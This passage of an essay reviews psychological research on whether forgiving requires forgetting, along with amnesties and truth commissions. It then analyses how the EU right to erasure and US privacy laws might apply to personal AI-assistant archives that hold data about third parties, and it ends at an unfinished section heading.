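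In *The Ethics of Memory* (2002), Avishai Margalit compares two biblical images of forgiveness. In one, God blots out a sin so that no trace remains. In the other, God covers the sin, but it remains underneath. Margalit thinks the second is the better model for people, who cannot forget at will but can decide not to let an injury govern how they act. Blotting out a sin resembles deleting a record, and covering it resembles suppressing one.

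In *Forgiving Unbound*, Caravà and McCarroll take the case for forgetting more seriously. They start from the common view that to forgive is to overcome anger or resentment, or at least greatly reduce it. Any surviving memory of the wrong might bring the anger back, so only total forgetting would remove the risk. But total forgetting would also remove the knowledge that anyone did wrong, which forgiving requires. Drawing on the philosopher Jeffrey Blustein, they propose that the forgiver should keep the gist of the event and actively forget its emotional details. The man would still know that his sister had accused him of dodging a debt, but would forget how he felt when he read the accusation.

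An archive could disrupt this arrangement, because his own replies from that night record how he felt. How much that matters depends on whether people who forgive actually forget such details.

### When forgiving comes first

In 2014 Noreen, Bierman and MacLeod, in *Forgiving you is hard, but forgetting seems easy*, reported what they believed was the first evidence linking forgiveness with deliberate forgetting. Thirty students at the University of St Andrews read 40 invented wrongs and said which they would forgive. In one, a professor wrongly accuses them of plagiarism, the university expels them, and the professor later tries to get them reinstated. One to two weeks afterwards, the students memorised 24 of the scenarios, half of them forgiven, each paired with an unrelated word. They then went through the think/no-think procedure, in which they saw some of the words 16 times each and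 either recalled the scenario or kept it out of mind. Finally, they tried to recall all 24:

| Percentage of scenarios recalled | Told to recall | Not practised | Told to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgiven | 77.5 | 60.8 | 38.3 |
| Not forgiven | 69.2 | 63.3 | 61.7 |

Avoiding forgiven scenarios reduced recall by about 22 percentage points (roughly one of the four scenarios in that group), but avoiding unforgiven ones made almost no difference.

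However, the students themselves chose which wrongs to forgive, and they rated the unforgiven ones as much more serious, at an average of 6.6 out of 7 compared with 4.0 for the forgiven ones. Serious wrongs may simply be harder to keep out of mind. Other researchers have also had trouble reproducing the think/no-think effect itself.

The experiment does not support the idea that forgetting leads to forgiveness. At the end, the students reread all the scenarios and said again whether they would forgive each person. Trying to keep a wrong out of mind had not made them significantly more willing to forgive it.

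In *Forgive and Forget*, Lichtenfeld, Buechner and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to forgive, which avoided the problem of letting them choose what to forgive. They distinguished decisional from emotional forgiveness. Decisional forgiveness is a resolution not to take revenge and to treat the other person well, which someone can make while still holding a grudge. In emotional forgiveness, sympathy replaces resentment.

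Their participants were 42 students in Germany, all women. Each imagined a fellow student who had either left the work on a group presentation to others or taken the credit for someone else's idea. She then saw 20 words describing the offender, ten of which fitted the offence, such as "lazy" or "egoistic". For the next 45 seconds, one group resolved to behave well towards the offender, another tried to empathise and wish her something good, and a third thought about their own reactions. After two minutes of arithmetic, they wrote down as many of the words as they could:

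| Average number of words recalled | Empathised | Resolved to behave well | Thought about own reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that fitted the offence, out of 10 | 1.64 | 2.53 | 2.54 |
| Other words, out of 10 | 2.36 | 1.87 | 1.85 |

Those who empathised remembered about one word fewer that fitted the offence, but they did not remember significantly fewer words overall. They had lost some of the hostile description of the offender, but after only a few minutes they surely still remembered what she had done, though nobody tested this. A later experiment, *The Influence of Decisional and Emotional Forgiveness on Attributions*, found a similar shift in judgement, with people who forgave emotionally holding the offender less responsible and putting more of the blame on the situation.

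Noreen and MacLeod, two of the three researchers behind the 2014 experiment, reported three more studies in *Moving On or Deciding to Let Go* (2020). They proposed that emotional forgiveness makes a wrong feel further away, so that people think of it more abstractly and its details become easier to forget. In the first study, 180 people imagined discovering that a partner was having an affair. Those who tried to empathise with the partner felt more distant from the affair than those who only resolved to behave well. They also preferred more abstract descriptions of everyday actions, such as "gaining knowledge" rather than "following lines of print" for reading.

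In the other two studies, the researchers told people to forget material they had just learned. People who had forgiven emotionally forgot more of it, whether the wrong was real or invented. But they also forgot more of the material unrelated to the offence.

### Wrongs that people forgive and still remember

Larger studies of real wrongs suggest otherwise. *The Emotional Impact of Forgiveness on Autobiographical Memories of Past Wrongdoings* (Fernández-Miranda, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which a total of 1,479 people recalled actual wrongs, some forgiven and some not, and rated their memories. The most common wrongs were infidelity and fights between friends or coworkers. Forgiven wrongs were less upsetting to recall, but people reported remembering them just as vividly and in as much detail as unforgiven ones. The researchers call this emotional fading.

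The lead researcher, Gabriela Fernández-Miranda, became interested in the subject because victims of atrocities in Colombia's armed conflict had forgiven the people responsible. *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn't reshape memories* (Dolan, 2025) reports that her participants had thought and talked about forgiven wrongs as often as unforgiven ones. This weakens one plausible explanation, relayed in the John Templeton Foundation's *does forgiveness lead to forgetting*, that people who forgive dwell less on the injury and so let their bad feelings fade as they normally would.

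*Memories of forgiven wrongs* (Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues, 2026) reports two further studies, with 1,007 people, that found the same pattern whether the wrong was mild or severe and whether or not the offender was close to the victim. People who had forgiven also remembered having been just as upset at the time. That is a problem for Caravà and McCarroll, who expect forgivers to lose the emotional details. They could reply that knowing how angry one was is a kind of gist, and differs from feeling the anger again.

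The most severe cases come from a conference poster by Fernández-Miranda, Faul and colleagues (2026), *Phenomenological and physiological differences between forgiven and not forgiven remembered wrongdoings*, which compares American students with Colombian victims of serious war crimes. In both groups, greater forgiveness went with less negative feeling during recall and made no difference to the details. The team also measured activity in the muscle that pulls the eyebrows together in a frown. When people recalled wrongs they had largely forgiven, this muscle was strongly active at first, then relaxed as they kept remembering. So even a forgiven wrong may hurt briefly when recalled.

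### Why the findings differ

Imagined wrongs may be easier to forget than real ones, but this cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Noreen and MacLeod also found more forgetting with real wrongs. It may matter more that participants in the 2014 experiment and in Noreen and MacLeod's later forgetting studies were trying to forget, whereas Fernández-Miranda's were trying to remember. Forgiving might make it easier to put a memory aside without making the memory any weaker when people try to recall it. Lichtenfeld's students were not trying to forget, but they were recalling adjectives rather than events.

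The studies also measured memory in different ways. Noreen and colleagues checked people's answers against the original scenarios. Fernández-Miranda and colleagues relied on people's own ratings of how detailed their memories were. A memory can be vivid and wrong, as it was for many of the students who wrote down where they were when Challenger exploded. If forgivers remembered an offender's worst remark as milder than it was, these ratings would not show it.

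Another problem with asking people to recall a wrong they have forgiven is that they can only choose one they still remember. If a woman has forgiven her brother for twenty slights and forgotten eighteen of them, she will describe one of the other two, probably in detail. The studies of real wrongs therefore show that people can forgive while remembering clearly, but they don't show how many forgiven wrongs people have forgotten.

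That is still enough to refute the claim that forgiving always requires forgetting. The evidence that forgiving makes forgetting easier comes from small experiments, so I would not put much weight on it alone. The studies of real wrongs also don't settle the direction of cause, because people may forgive more readily once their feelings have faded for some other reason.

 

### How forgiveness grows

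Forgiving usually takes time. McCullough, Luna and colleagues, in *On the Form and Function of Forgiving*, measured how much. In the first of two studies, they followed 372 American students who had recently suffered a wrong, most often at the hands of a boyfriend, girlfriend or friend. The students repeatedly answered questions about whether they wanted revenge, wanted to avoid the person or wished them well. The researchers combined the answers into one score, which falls as people forgive, and compared several curves. They settled on a logarithmic one:

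unforgiveness = *a* + *b* × ln(days since the wrong)

Here *a* is the starting level and *b*, which is negative for most people, sets how fast they forgive. Every tenfold increase in time brings the same amount of forgiveness. A person forgives as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100, or between day 100 and day 1,000, which is nearly three years after the wrong.

After three months, the typical student's odds of giving a more forgiving answer instead of the next one down had risen about sevenfold (two log-odds units). A curve that eventually turned back towards unforgiveness fitted the data slightly better, but the researchers rejected it as unrealistic and suspected that frequent questionnaires had caused this. The first study followed nobody for more than 100 days, so applying the chosen curve to a quarrel from 2014 means extrapolating far beyond the data.

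In the second study, people also forgave more if they thought the relationship was still valuable to them. McCullough and colleagues describe an experiment by Wohl and McGrath (2007), who asked people to mark a wrong on a timeline. When the researchers changed the ends of the line so that the wrong seemed longer ago, people reported more forgiveness, although no more time had passed.

How forgiving somebody feels also fluctuates. *Forgiveness, Forbearance, and Time*, an earlier paper by McCullough, Fincham and Tsang, separates a lasting trend from temporary changes, after which the person returns to the trend.

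### Reading the original words again

None of these studies showed people the original words of a real quarrel years after they had forgiven it, so the evidence about rereading is indirect. It gives reasons for both worry and reassurance.

If a wrong is easier to forgive when it seems long ago, as the timeline experiment suggests, an email that makes it seem recent could make it harder to forgive. Noreen and MacLeod's theory predicts the same, because it links forgiving to an abstract view of the wrong, and the email's exact sentences are concrete and would work against that view.

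*Forgiveness Updates Interpersonal Memories to Be Less Negative* (Wu, Broom and colleagues, 2026) offers more reassuring evidence. Participants in a brain scanner looked at unpleasant pictures that they believed two other people had picked for them. One of the two then apologised, and the other was offhand about it. The researchers asked participants to forgive the one who had apologised and only to look again at the other's pictures. When participants saw all the pictures again a day later, those from the person they had forgiven still upset them less. Activity patterns in two brain regions, one involved in understanding other people and one in remembering events, suggested that what participants had considered while forgiving had become part of the memory. The researchers call this "forgive and update".

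Here people saw the original material again, and their forgiveness lasted. But the injury was a nasty picture, and the delay was one day. The analysis excluded 14 people who suspected that nobody had really chosen the pictures, which left only 23. The apology was also given together with the request to forgive, so either could have produced the result.

People can also change a memory when they recall it. *Finding positive meaning in memories of negative events adaptively updates memory* (Speer, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which people recalled a bad event and then concentrated on something good about it. They remembered the event more positively a week later, and still did after two months. Users of the Echo app also described bad events more kindly when they reread their entries, though only a few weeks had passed.

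These findings suggest that the effect of rereading depends on what the reader does next. A man who reads his sister's accusation and then thinks about how frightened she was that month is doing something like what Speer's participants did. If he reads it while preparing for an argument, he is rehearsing the grievance. Either way, he may at first feel a flash of the old anger, and it is unknown whether that would pass like an ordinary bad day or slow the longer trend towards forgiveness.

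### Reconciliation ceremonies in Sierra Leone

The best experiment on confronting the past took place in villages rather than among couples or siblings. Sierra Leone's civil war, from 1991 to 2002, often set neighbours against each other, and years later many victims still lived near the people who had harmed them. A local organisation, Fambul Tok ("family talk" in Krio), arranged ceremonies where victims described what had happened to them, and perpetrators confessed and asked for forgiveness. The organisation neither paid victims nor punished perpetrators.

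*Reconciling After Civil Conflict Increases Social Capital but Decreases Individual Well-Being* (Jacobus Cilliers, Oeindrila Dube and Bilal Siddiqi, 2016) reports a study of 2,383 people in 200 villages, which were randomly assigned either to receive a reconciliation programme or to serve as a comparison. In villages with the programme, people forgave perpetrators more, had larger social networks and contributed more to shared projects such as public facilities. They also had worse symptoms of depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. The benefits and the harm both lasted in a subset of villages that the researchers surveyed after 9 months and again after 31.

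This is strong evidence that forgiveness can grow when people bring a wrong up again, even a terrible one. But forgiveness and distress rose in the same villages, which complicates the emotional fading account, in which forgiveness goes with less distress. The villagers who forgave may not have been the ones who suffered most from the ceremonies, or some may have decided to forgive without feeling any better. We can't tell which from the published averages.

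The experiment tested the whole programme, so it cannot separate the effects of hearing a confession from those of reliving the war in public. A single ceremony also differs greatly from trauma therapy, which usually involves revisiting painful memories over many sessions with a trained person. The results suggest that something can repair a relationship without healing the people in it.

### Amnesties and truth commissions

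Some societies have tried to make peace by agreeing not to bring up the past. In 404 BC, after Athens lost a long war with Sparta, a group called the Thirty took power and killed some 1,500 people, according to the *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work attributed to Aristotle. The democrats won the city back the following year. Under the settlement, citizens swore an oath not to recall past wrongs against each other. The oath did not protect the Thirty or a few other officials unless they submitted to a public examination of their conduct.

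The Athenians did not forget, and speakers in court still mentioned what their opponents had done under the Thirty. The oath mainly prevented people from using those events as grounds for prosecution or revenge, which is close to Margalit's idea of covering a wrong without blotting it out. The city could enforce the oath brutally. According to the same ancient work, when one returning democrat began to stir up old grievances, the politician Archinus persuaded the council to execute him without trial.

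Spain made a similar choice after the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975. A 1977 amnesty law freed political prisoners, as the opposition had demanded, and protected the dictatorship's officials from prosecution. The main parties informally agreed not to use the civil war and its aftermath against each other, in what became known as the pact of forgetting. The political scientist Paloma Aguilar argues that people supported the pact because they remembered the war so well and feared another. Historians continued to write about the war, so here too the silence was mostly political.

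Critics of such agreements object that silence harms some people far more than others. Franco's side had honoured its own dead for almost forty years, while many families of his victims did not know where their relatives were buried. Under the pact, officials kept their freedom and often their reputations, and the families went on waiting. Parliament passed laws in 2007 and 2022 to recognise the victims and help find the graves, but by then many of the widows and children had died. Defenders answer that Spain became a stable democracy, which few people took for granted in 1977, though nobody can know whether it would have done so with trials.

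South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which began hearings in 1996, could grant amnesty for politically motivated crimes, but only to individuals who applied and fully disclosed what they had done. More than 20,000 people gave statements as victims. The John Templeton Foundation quotes Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who led the commission, describing its aim as closing the door on the past "in order not to allow it to imprison us". Tutu said explicitly that he did not mean forgetting it.

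This only partly met the objection to the Spanish pact. Families could learn what had happened, but the amnesty took away their right to see the killers tried or to sue them. Relatives of the murdered activist Steve Biko challenged it in court for that reason and lost. Like the villagers in Sierra Leone, people who gave evidence had to relive what had happened to them for the sake of a peace that others would share.

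### What carries over to a private archive

The stakes are usually lower in a family than in a state, but the Athenian oath still helps to separate having a record from using it. A brother and sister could make a similar agreement to keep their emails from 2014 but not quote them in arguments. That seems more realistic than expecting either of them to forget, and they can still check what was said if they need to.

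Such an agreement is fair only if the person who was wronged freely accepts it and can withdraw from it. The Spanish objection applies even more strongly to a violent marriage, where the partner who did the harm gains most from a promise never to mention the past.

Putting a record away may be enough to help somebody forgive. Caravà and McCarroll point out that people already manage their memories by moving objects, for instance by putting an old friend's photograph in the attic, giving it away or throwing it out. They cite research in which people without reminders forgot the details of an event but remembered its gist, which they think is what forgiveness needs. They also discuss Otto, the man with Alzheimer's who relies on a notebook. If a fire destroys the notebook, he loses what he wrote, but if his cousin covers a page with stickers, he loses only his access to it. Covering the page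 has an advantage for somebody who wants to forgive, because the stickers can be removed.

The Sierra Leone study suggests caution about going back over the evidence by oneself. Villagers heard their neighbours confess, and many still felt worse afterwards. A man who asks his assistant for everything his sister wrote about the loan gets the painful messages without her explanation, her apology or her company. A reasonable guess is that he would feel some of the same distress and gain less from it, though no study has compared the two. He might do better to ask her about the loan at the cottage. If they then agree to leave the quarrel alone, the agreement will have to cover both archives, because she has copies of the emails too.

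## How far does the right to be forgotten reach into a personal archive?

Sometimes one person wants a record erased and another wants to keep it. In Europe, the right to be forgotten lets people have certain personal data erased, or removed from search results for their name. Judges and legislators shaped this right with search engines, companies and public bodies in mind. Companies often store personal archives too, but individuals build these archives for private use, and much of the material is about other people.

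### A newspaper notice from 1998

The leading case is *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), decided by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). In early 1998 the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction to recover social security debts from Mario Costeja González. Twelve years later, a Google search for his name still returned them, although he said he had resolved the matter years before. He asked Spain's data protection agency to make the newspaper remove or alter the pages, and to make Google stop linking to them.

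The agency rejected his complaint against the newspaper because the labour ministry had ordered it to publish the notices to attract as many bidders as possible. The agency upheld his complaint against Google, and Google challenged that decision in court.

The CJEU held that Google was a controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Google found, indexed and ranked the notices, though it had not written them. The court reasoned that a search for a person's name gives any internet user "a structured overview" of what the internet contains about that person, connecting facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The links could therefore intrude on his privacy more than the newspaper's own pages did.

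Google had to remove the links from the results for Costeja's name, unless the Spanish court found a special public interest in them. This applied even though the notices were true and La Vanguardia had published them lawfully. Under the Court of Justice's test, accurate information can become "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive" as time passes, and these notices were sixteen years old. Costeja did not have to show that the links had harmed him. A politician might have lost, because the public can have a stronger reason to know about a politician's debts.

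Delisting is a narrow form of suppression. It removes a link from the results of a search on a person's name, but the page stays online and other searches can still lead to it. The court had practical reasons for not making people go to the publisher first. Publishers can rely on legal protections for journalism that a search engine probably cannot, copies spread easily from site to site, and EU law does not apply to every site.

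The court's description of a name search also fits an assistant that answers questions about a man's sister from thirty years of his messages. But anybody could look up Costeja on Google, while usually few people besides the owner can search a personal archive.

### Grounds for erasure, and exceptions

Costeja relied on a directive from 1995. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, replaced it in 2018 and made the right to erasure explicit in Article 17. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) summarises the six grounds. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together Europe's data protection regulators.) A person needs only one of them:

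| Ground | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose | A driver asked an insurer for a quote but never took out a policy |
| The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis | A woman who let an app keep her voice recordings changes her mind |
| The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue | A man no longer wants a company to use his data for marketing |
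| The controller processed the data unlawfully | An app copied a user's address book without any legal basis |
| EU or national law requires erasure | A statute sets a deadline for deleting telephone records |
| An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent | An adult regrets what she posted on a site at the age of 12 |

The insurer is a real case from Malta, where the regulator ordered the company to erase the driver's data.

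*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists five exceptions to the right. A controller may keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archives and research in the public interest, or for legal claims. So a newspaper can often keep a true story, and a landlord can keep the emails he needs to defend a lawsuit. A controller normally has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if it explains why.

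### Later rulings on old news

In 2019 the CJEU held that EU law does not require Google to delist links worldwide. France's regulator had fined Google for removing links only from its European sites, since a person in Paris could still find them on google.com. Under the ruling, Google must delist across the EU and seriously discourage people there from reaching the links another way. National authorities may still order worldwide delisting in a particular case if they first weigh privacy against freedom of information.

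On the same day, in *GC and Others*, the court considered old reports of criminal proceedings. Even where the public interest justifies keeping a link to such a report, the search engine must list pages showing the current legal position first. If a man has been acquitted, for example, the report of his arrest should not be the top result. A similar rule for personal archives would require an assistant to put a sister's recent invitation ahead of her old accusation, even if the accusation matched the query more closely.

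In *TU and RE v Google*, a 2022 case, two investment managers wanted Google to delist articles that they called inaccurate. The court held that Google must delist a page if the person supplies enough evidence that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not have to sue the publisher first. But Google need not investigate the facts itself, so someone who knows that a page is wrong but can't prove it will probably lose.

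The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, went further in *Hurbain v Belgium* (2023) by allowing changes to the source itself. In 1994 the newspaper Le Soir named a driver who had caused a crash that killed two people. A court later convicted him, and he obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online, which made the article easy to find. Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with an X in the online version.

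The human rights court upheld the order by twelve votes to five. It considered how long ago the crash was, whether the article was still of public interest, whether the driver was well known, how the article affected him and how much the change restricted the press. He was a doctor with no public role, and the paper edition kept his name. As in *Google Spain*, the article had stayed the same since publication but had become easier to find.

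### Is a diary exempt?

All of these cases concerned information a publisher had made public. Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR exempts a person's "purely personal or household activity", which covers most diaries, letters and family albums. Without the exemption, a man might owe his sister a formal reply if she asked him to erase her emails.

Two CJEU rulings under the older directive show where the exemption ends. In 1998 Bodil Lindqvist, a church volunteer in Sweden, made web pages about herself and 18 colleagues. She mentioned that one of them had injured her foot and was working half-time for medical reasons. She meant no harm, and she took the pages down when she learned that some colleagues objected. The court held in 2003 that the exemption did not cover her pages, because an indefinite number of people could read them.

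After attacks on his home in the Czech Republic, František Ryneš put up a camera that covered his entrance, the public footpath and the house opposite. When someone broke a window with a catapult, the recording helped the police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the camera. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that using a fixed camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely household activity. Ryneš therefore had to follow data protection law, although that law might still have allowed him to use the camera to protect his family. The same reasoning could apply to a lifelogging camera that runs all day in the street, but the court was not considering wearable devices.

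The exemption does not extend to companies that provide the tools. Under the GDPR's introductory text, the law applies to "controllers or processors which provide the means" for household activities. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. A man can therefore keep his sister's emails without any duty to her under the GDPR, but the company that stores and searches them may have duties to them both.

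If he runs the assistant entirely on his own computer, there may be no company for her to ask. That set-up is often better for his privacy, but it leaves the people in his archive with fewer rights.

### A former partner asks for erasure

Suppose Marta and Daniel have separated after living together in Dublin for six years. Daniel's assistant can search his email, photos and past chats, which include Marta's messages, their holiday pictures and long conversations in which he told the assistant about the break-up. The assistant has also saved its own note, "Marta has a drinking problem". Marta asks the company that runs the assistant to erase everything about her.

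Daniel is probably exempt, so Marta needs to show that the company is a controller. The company could argue that it is only a processor of the stored emails, because Daniel chooses what to keep. That argument is weaker for the note, because the company designed the software to draw conclusions about the people in a user's life and decided what kinds of conclusion to save. In *Fashion ID* (2019), a case about a Facebook button on a shop's website, the CJEU held that a business can be a controller for some operations and not for others.

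In *Russmedia* (December 2025), the court also treated an online marketplace as a controller of the personal data in a user's advertisement, which falsely offered a woman's sexual services. The advertisement was public and the marketplace profited from publishing it, so the ruling gives Marta only limited help with private messages. If the company is just a processor for the emails, she faces a gap in the law, because the only possible controller is Daniel.

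The company first has to check that the request really comes from Marta. Then it must work out which records concern her, which could be difficult because Daniel may refer to her by a nickname. A thorough search would mean going through his private archive at his former partner's request. Even confirming that the company holds something about her could reveal that Daniel uses the assistant and talks to it about her.

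Marta's best general ground for erasure is an objection. She never gave the company consent, so she cannot withdraw it, and the company can argue that Daniel still needs the data. Companies often claim a "legitimate interest" in holding data about people who are not their customers. If this one does, Marta can object for reasons specific to her situation, such as her fear of Daniel. The company must then stop processing her data unless it can show compelling reasons that override hers.

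She can also argue that the note is unlawful. A drinking problem is health data, which companies may process only on a short list of grounds, such as the person's explicit consent. The CJEU has interpreted such sensitive categories broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing sensitive data because it could reveal the official's sexual orientation. If courts applied that reading strictly to private archives, almost any email about a relationship would be sensitive, so they may look for a way to avoid that result.

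Daniel has a right to private correspondence too. The break-up is part of his life, and he may want to write about it. He may also need the messages in a dispute over the deposit on their flat. If Marta had threatened him, erasing her messages would destroy his evidence. The exception for legal claims could protect it, but the company may not know that he is considering a claim unless it asks him. Asking would reveal her request to him, which could put her at risk if he had threatened her.

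A plausible decision would treat the parts of the archive differently:

| What Marta wants erased | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her messages and the holiday photos | Daniel keeps them | They are also part of his private life |
| What he told the assistant about her | Daniel keeps it | These are his own words and opinions |
| The assistant's note about her drinking | The company erases it | It is health data that she never agreed to |
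| Any copies the company uses to improve its models | The company stops using them | Daniel does not need this use |

These results are predictions, since the CJEU has not settled how the GDPR applies to an assistant's private notes about a third person. The division between emails and notes could also be hard to maintain. If Daniel's chats remain, the assistant may again infer from them that Marta has a drinking problem. To prevent this, the company would have to keep an instruction not to make that inference, and the instruction would itself record the claim.

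Virginia's privacy law addresses a similar difficulty by letting a company that got someone's data from another source keep a record of the deletion request and the minimum data needed to make sure the rest stays deleted.

### Correcting what the assistant concluded

Personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as facts. The CJEU established this in *Nowak* (2017), after an Irish trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked to see his script. The court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data. By the same logic, a conclusion that an assistant draws about Marta is her personal data, even though she never supplied it.

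*Nowak* also limits the right to correction. Whether data is accurate depends on its purpose. The trainee could not use the right to improve his wrong answers, because they accurately recorded what he had known on the day. If Daniel wrote in an email that Marta had stolen from him, the email accurately records what he wrote, whether or not she did it. But an assistant's note stating as fact that she is a thief could be inaccurate.

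Correcting such a note is technically much easier than correcting a language model, which doesn't store its claims about a person as text that an engineer can find and edit. In 2025 the campaign group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely told that he had murdered two of his children and received a 21-year sentence. In an earlier case, according to noyb, OpenAI said it could block a wrong date of birth from appearing but could not correct it.

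A company can, by contrast, find and edit a single entry in an assistant's memory. It can also hand over the entries, as OpenAI did for the users in Dash and colleagues' study.

Daniel has the same rights over notes about himself, and his requests are usually simpler because nobody else's interests conflict with his. When two people disagree about a fact, the GDPR provides an intermediate remedy called restriction. If Marta disputes the note about her drinking, she can demand that the company stop using it while it checks the note's accuracy. The company keeps the note meanwhile, so restriction is another legal form of suppression.

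### How well companies erase data

In 2025, 32 regulators examined how organisations handle erasure, and the EDPB published the results in February 2026. The regulators contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 answered. Most of those that answered had not received an erasure request in two years. Nearly two thirds of the regulators rated compliance as average.

The respondents were mostly public bodies and ordinary businesses, but several of their problems would also affect an archive. Some organisations treated closing an account as erasing the data. One thought the right did not cover emails at all. Many excluded back-ups by default, and half of the regulators raised concerns about this. Others kept records after removing or masking names, which does not count as erasure if somebody could still work out who the records are about. People are especially hard to anonymise in an archive, since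 a nickname, an address and a birthday may be enough to identify a former partner.

The EDPB also found organisations applying the exceptions without considering the individual case. But when regulators formally investigated, they found that most refusals were justified. The Dutch regulator fined a recruitment company €6,000 for ignoring requests, far below the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

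### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also stop a willing company from deleting data. The New York Times is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to preserve possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025, a judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered supposedly temporary chats and outputs generated for businesses that paid to use OpenAI's models, as Willison (2025) explains in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*.

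The order affected people who had no part in the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists users of the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT among them. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days. Under the order, the chat still disappeared from the user's screen, but a copy stayed in separate storage that only a small legal and security team could open. Customers of the Enterprise and Edu versions were exempt, as were businesses whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

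OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, but a more senior judge upheld it on 26 June (Rubenfeld and Whitford, 2025, *OpenAI must continue retaining ChatGPT conversation logs, US judge affirms*). The two sides then agreed to end the general duty to keep new data as of 26 September, and the court approved their agreement (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025, *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order*).

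The agreement requires OpenAI to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests that came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI could therefore erase a chat that somebody in Paris deleted that summer, but had to keep an identical one from Chicago. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of listed web domains, wherever the users are.

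European law may help explain the difference. The GDPR's exception for legal obligations covers only the law of the EU and its member states, so an American court order does not qualify. OpenAI might have relied on the exception for legal claims instead, but nobody tested that argument before the agreement.

In a separate dispute over evidence, the court ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, as the National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes a later order for 88 million more and for parts of the private journal of OpenAI's president, which shows that a court can demand a diary as well.

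A lawsuit can justify preserving some data, and victims of abuse rely on the same principle when they need old messages as evidence. But this order was too broad, because it covered the private chats of millions of people in case a few contained copied articles. Users who delete something should understand that a court can override the company's promise to delete it.

### Deletion rights in the United States

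The United States has no general federal right to erasure. About twenty states have broad privacy laws, and small differences in their wording could decide Marta's case. California lets people delete data that a business collected *from* them. Daniel supplied the information about Marta, so she would probably have no right to delete it there. Virginia's law covers data "provided by or obtained about" a person, which fits her case better.

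California's law treats inferences as personal information if a business uses them to build a profile, and in 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people have a right to see them. Since 2023 Californians have also been able to ask for corrections. These rights are more useful to an assistant's own user than to the people the user talks about.

Another California law, in force since 2015, lets minors remove things they posted, but not what others posted about them. The state also runs a service that lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker, and brokers have had to act on these requests since August 2026. The service is aimed at companies that sell data about people they have no direct relationship with, not at providers that store their customers' archives.

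### Spent convictions

Legal systems limited the use of old records long before search engines existed. In the United Kingdom, the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 allows many convictions to become "spent", which means the person can usually answer "no" when an employer asks about convictions. In England and Wales, this now happens one year after the end of a prison sentence of a year or less, and four years after the end of a sentence of between one and four years, provided the person is not convicted again in that time. Employers filling sensitive jobs, such as work with children, can still ask about some spent convictions.

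The conviction stays in police and court records, and the law, like the Athenian oath, mainly restricts what others may do with it. Publishing it is generally legal, but someone who does so out of malice can lose the defence that it was true.

In 2018 two businessmen with spent convictions asked the High Court in London to make Google delist reports about them. The judge considered it important, but not decisive, that the convictions were spent. He ruled for the man who had shown remorse and was unlikely to offend again. He ruled against the other because he had continued to mislead the public about his past, and people dealing with him still had reason to know about it.

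American courts have been less willing to let such laws affect what others publish. In 2010, Connecticut police arrested Lorraine Martin, a nurse, on drug charges that prosecutors later dropped. State law then treated her as though the arrest had never happened. She sued newspapers that had kept their reports online, but a federal appeals court ruled against her in 2015. The court reasoned that the reports were still true even though the law had changed her legal status.

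These laws suggest a workable approach for assistants, which could keep a record available for purposes such as protecting children but leave it out when somebody asks what an old friend is like. But nobody has set the period after which an unkind email should be left out, as legislatures have for convictions.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information might fall outside the GDPR even if somebody could use it to identify a person. Under that definition, a company storing an archive of chats about "M." might argue that it could not itself tell who M. was, and so had no obligations to her under the GDPR.

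The member states' governments rejected this change. The Council of the EU announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the position keeps the existing definition but would allow some uses of sensitive data for training AI, with new safeguards.

The European Parliament has yet to agree on its position, and negotiations between the institutions cannot start until it does. noyb's *Ranking* covers more than a thousand amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the privacy rules. In LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel* (2026), campaigners were still urging legislators on 19 November not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification. For now, the existing definition and Article 17 remain in force.

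Courts may change the right's reach sooner. When the EDPB reported in February, the CJEU had several erasure cases pending, including one about a Belgian diocese's baptism register.

### Does erasure restrict free speech?

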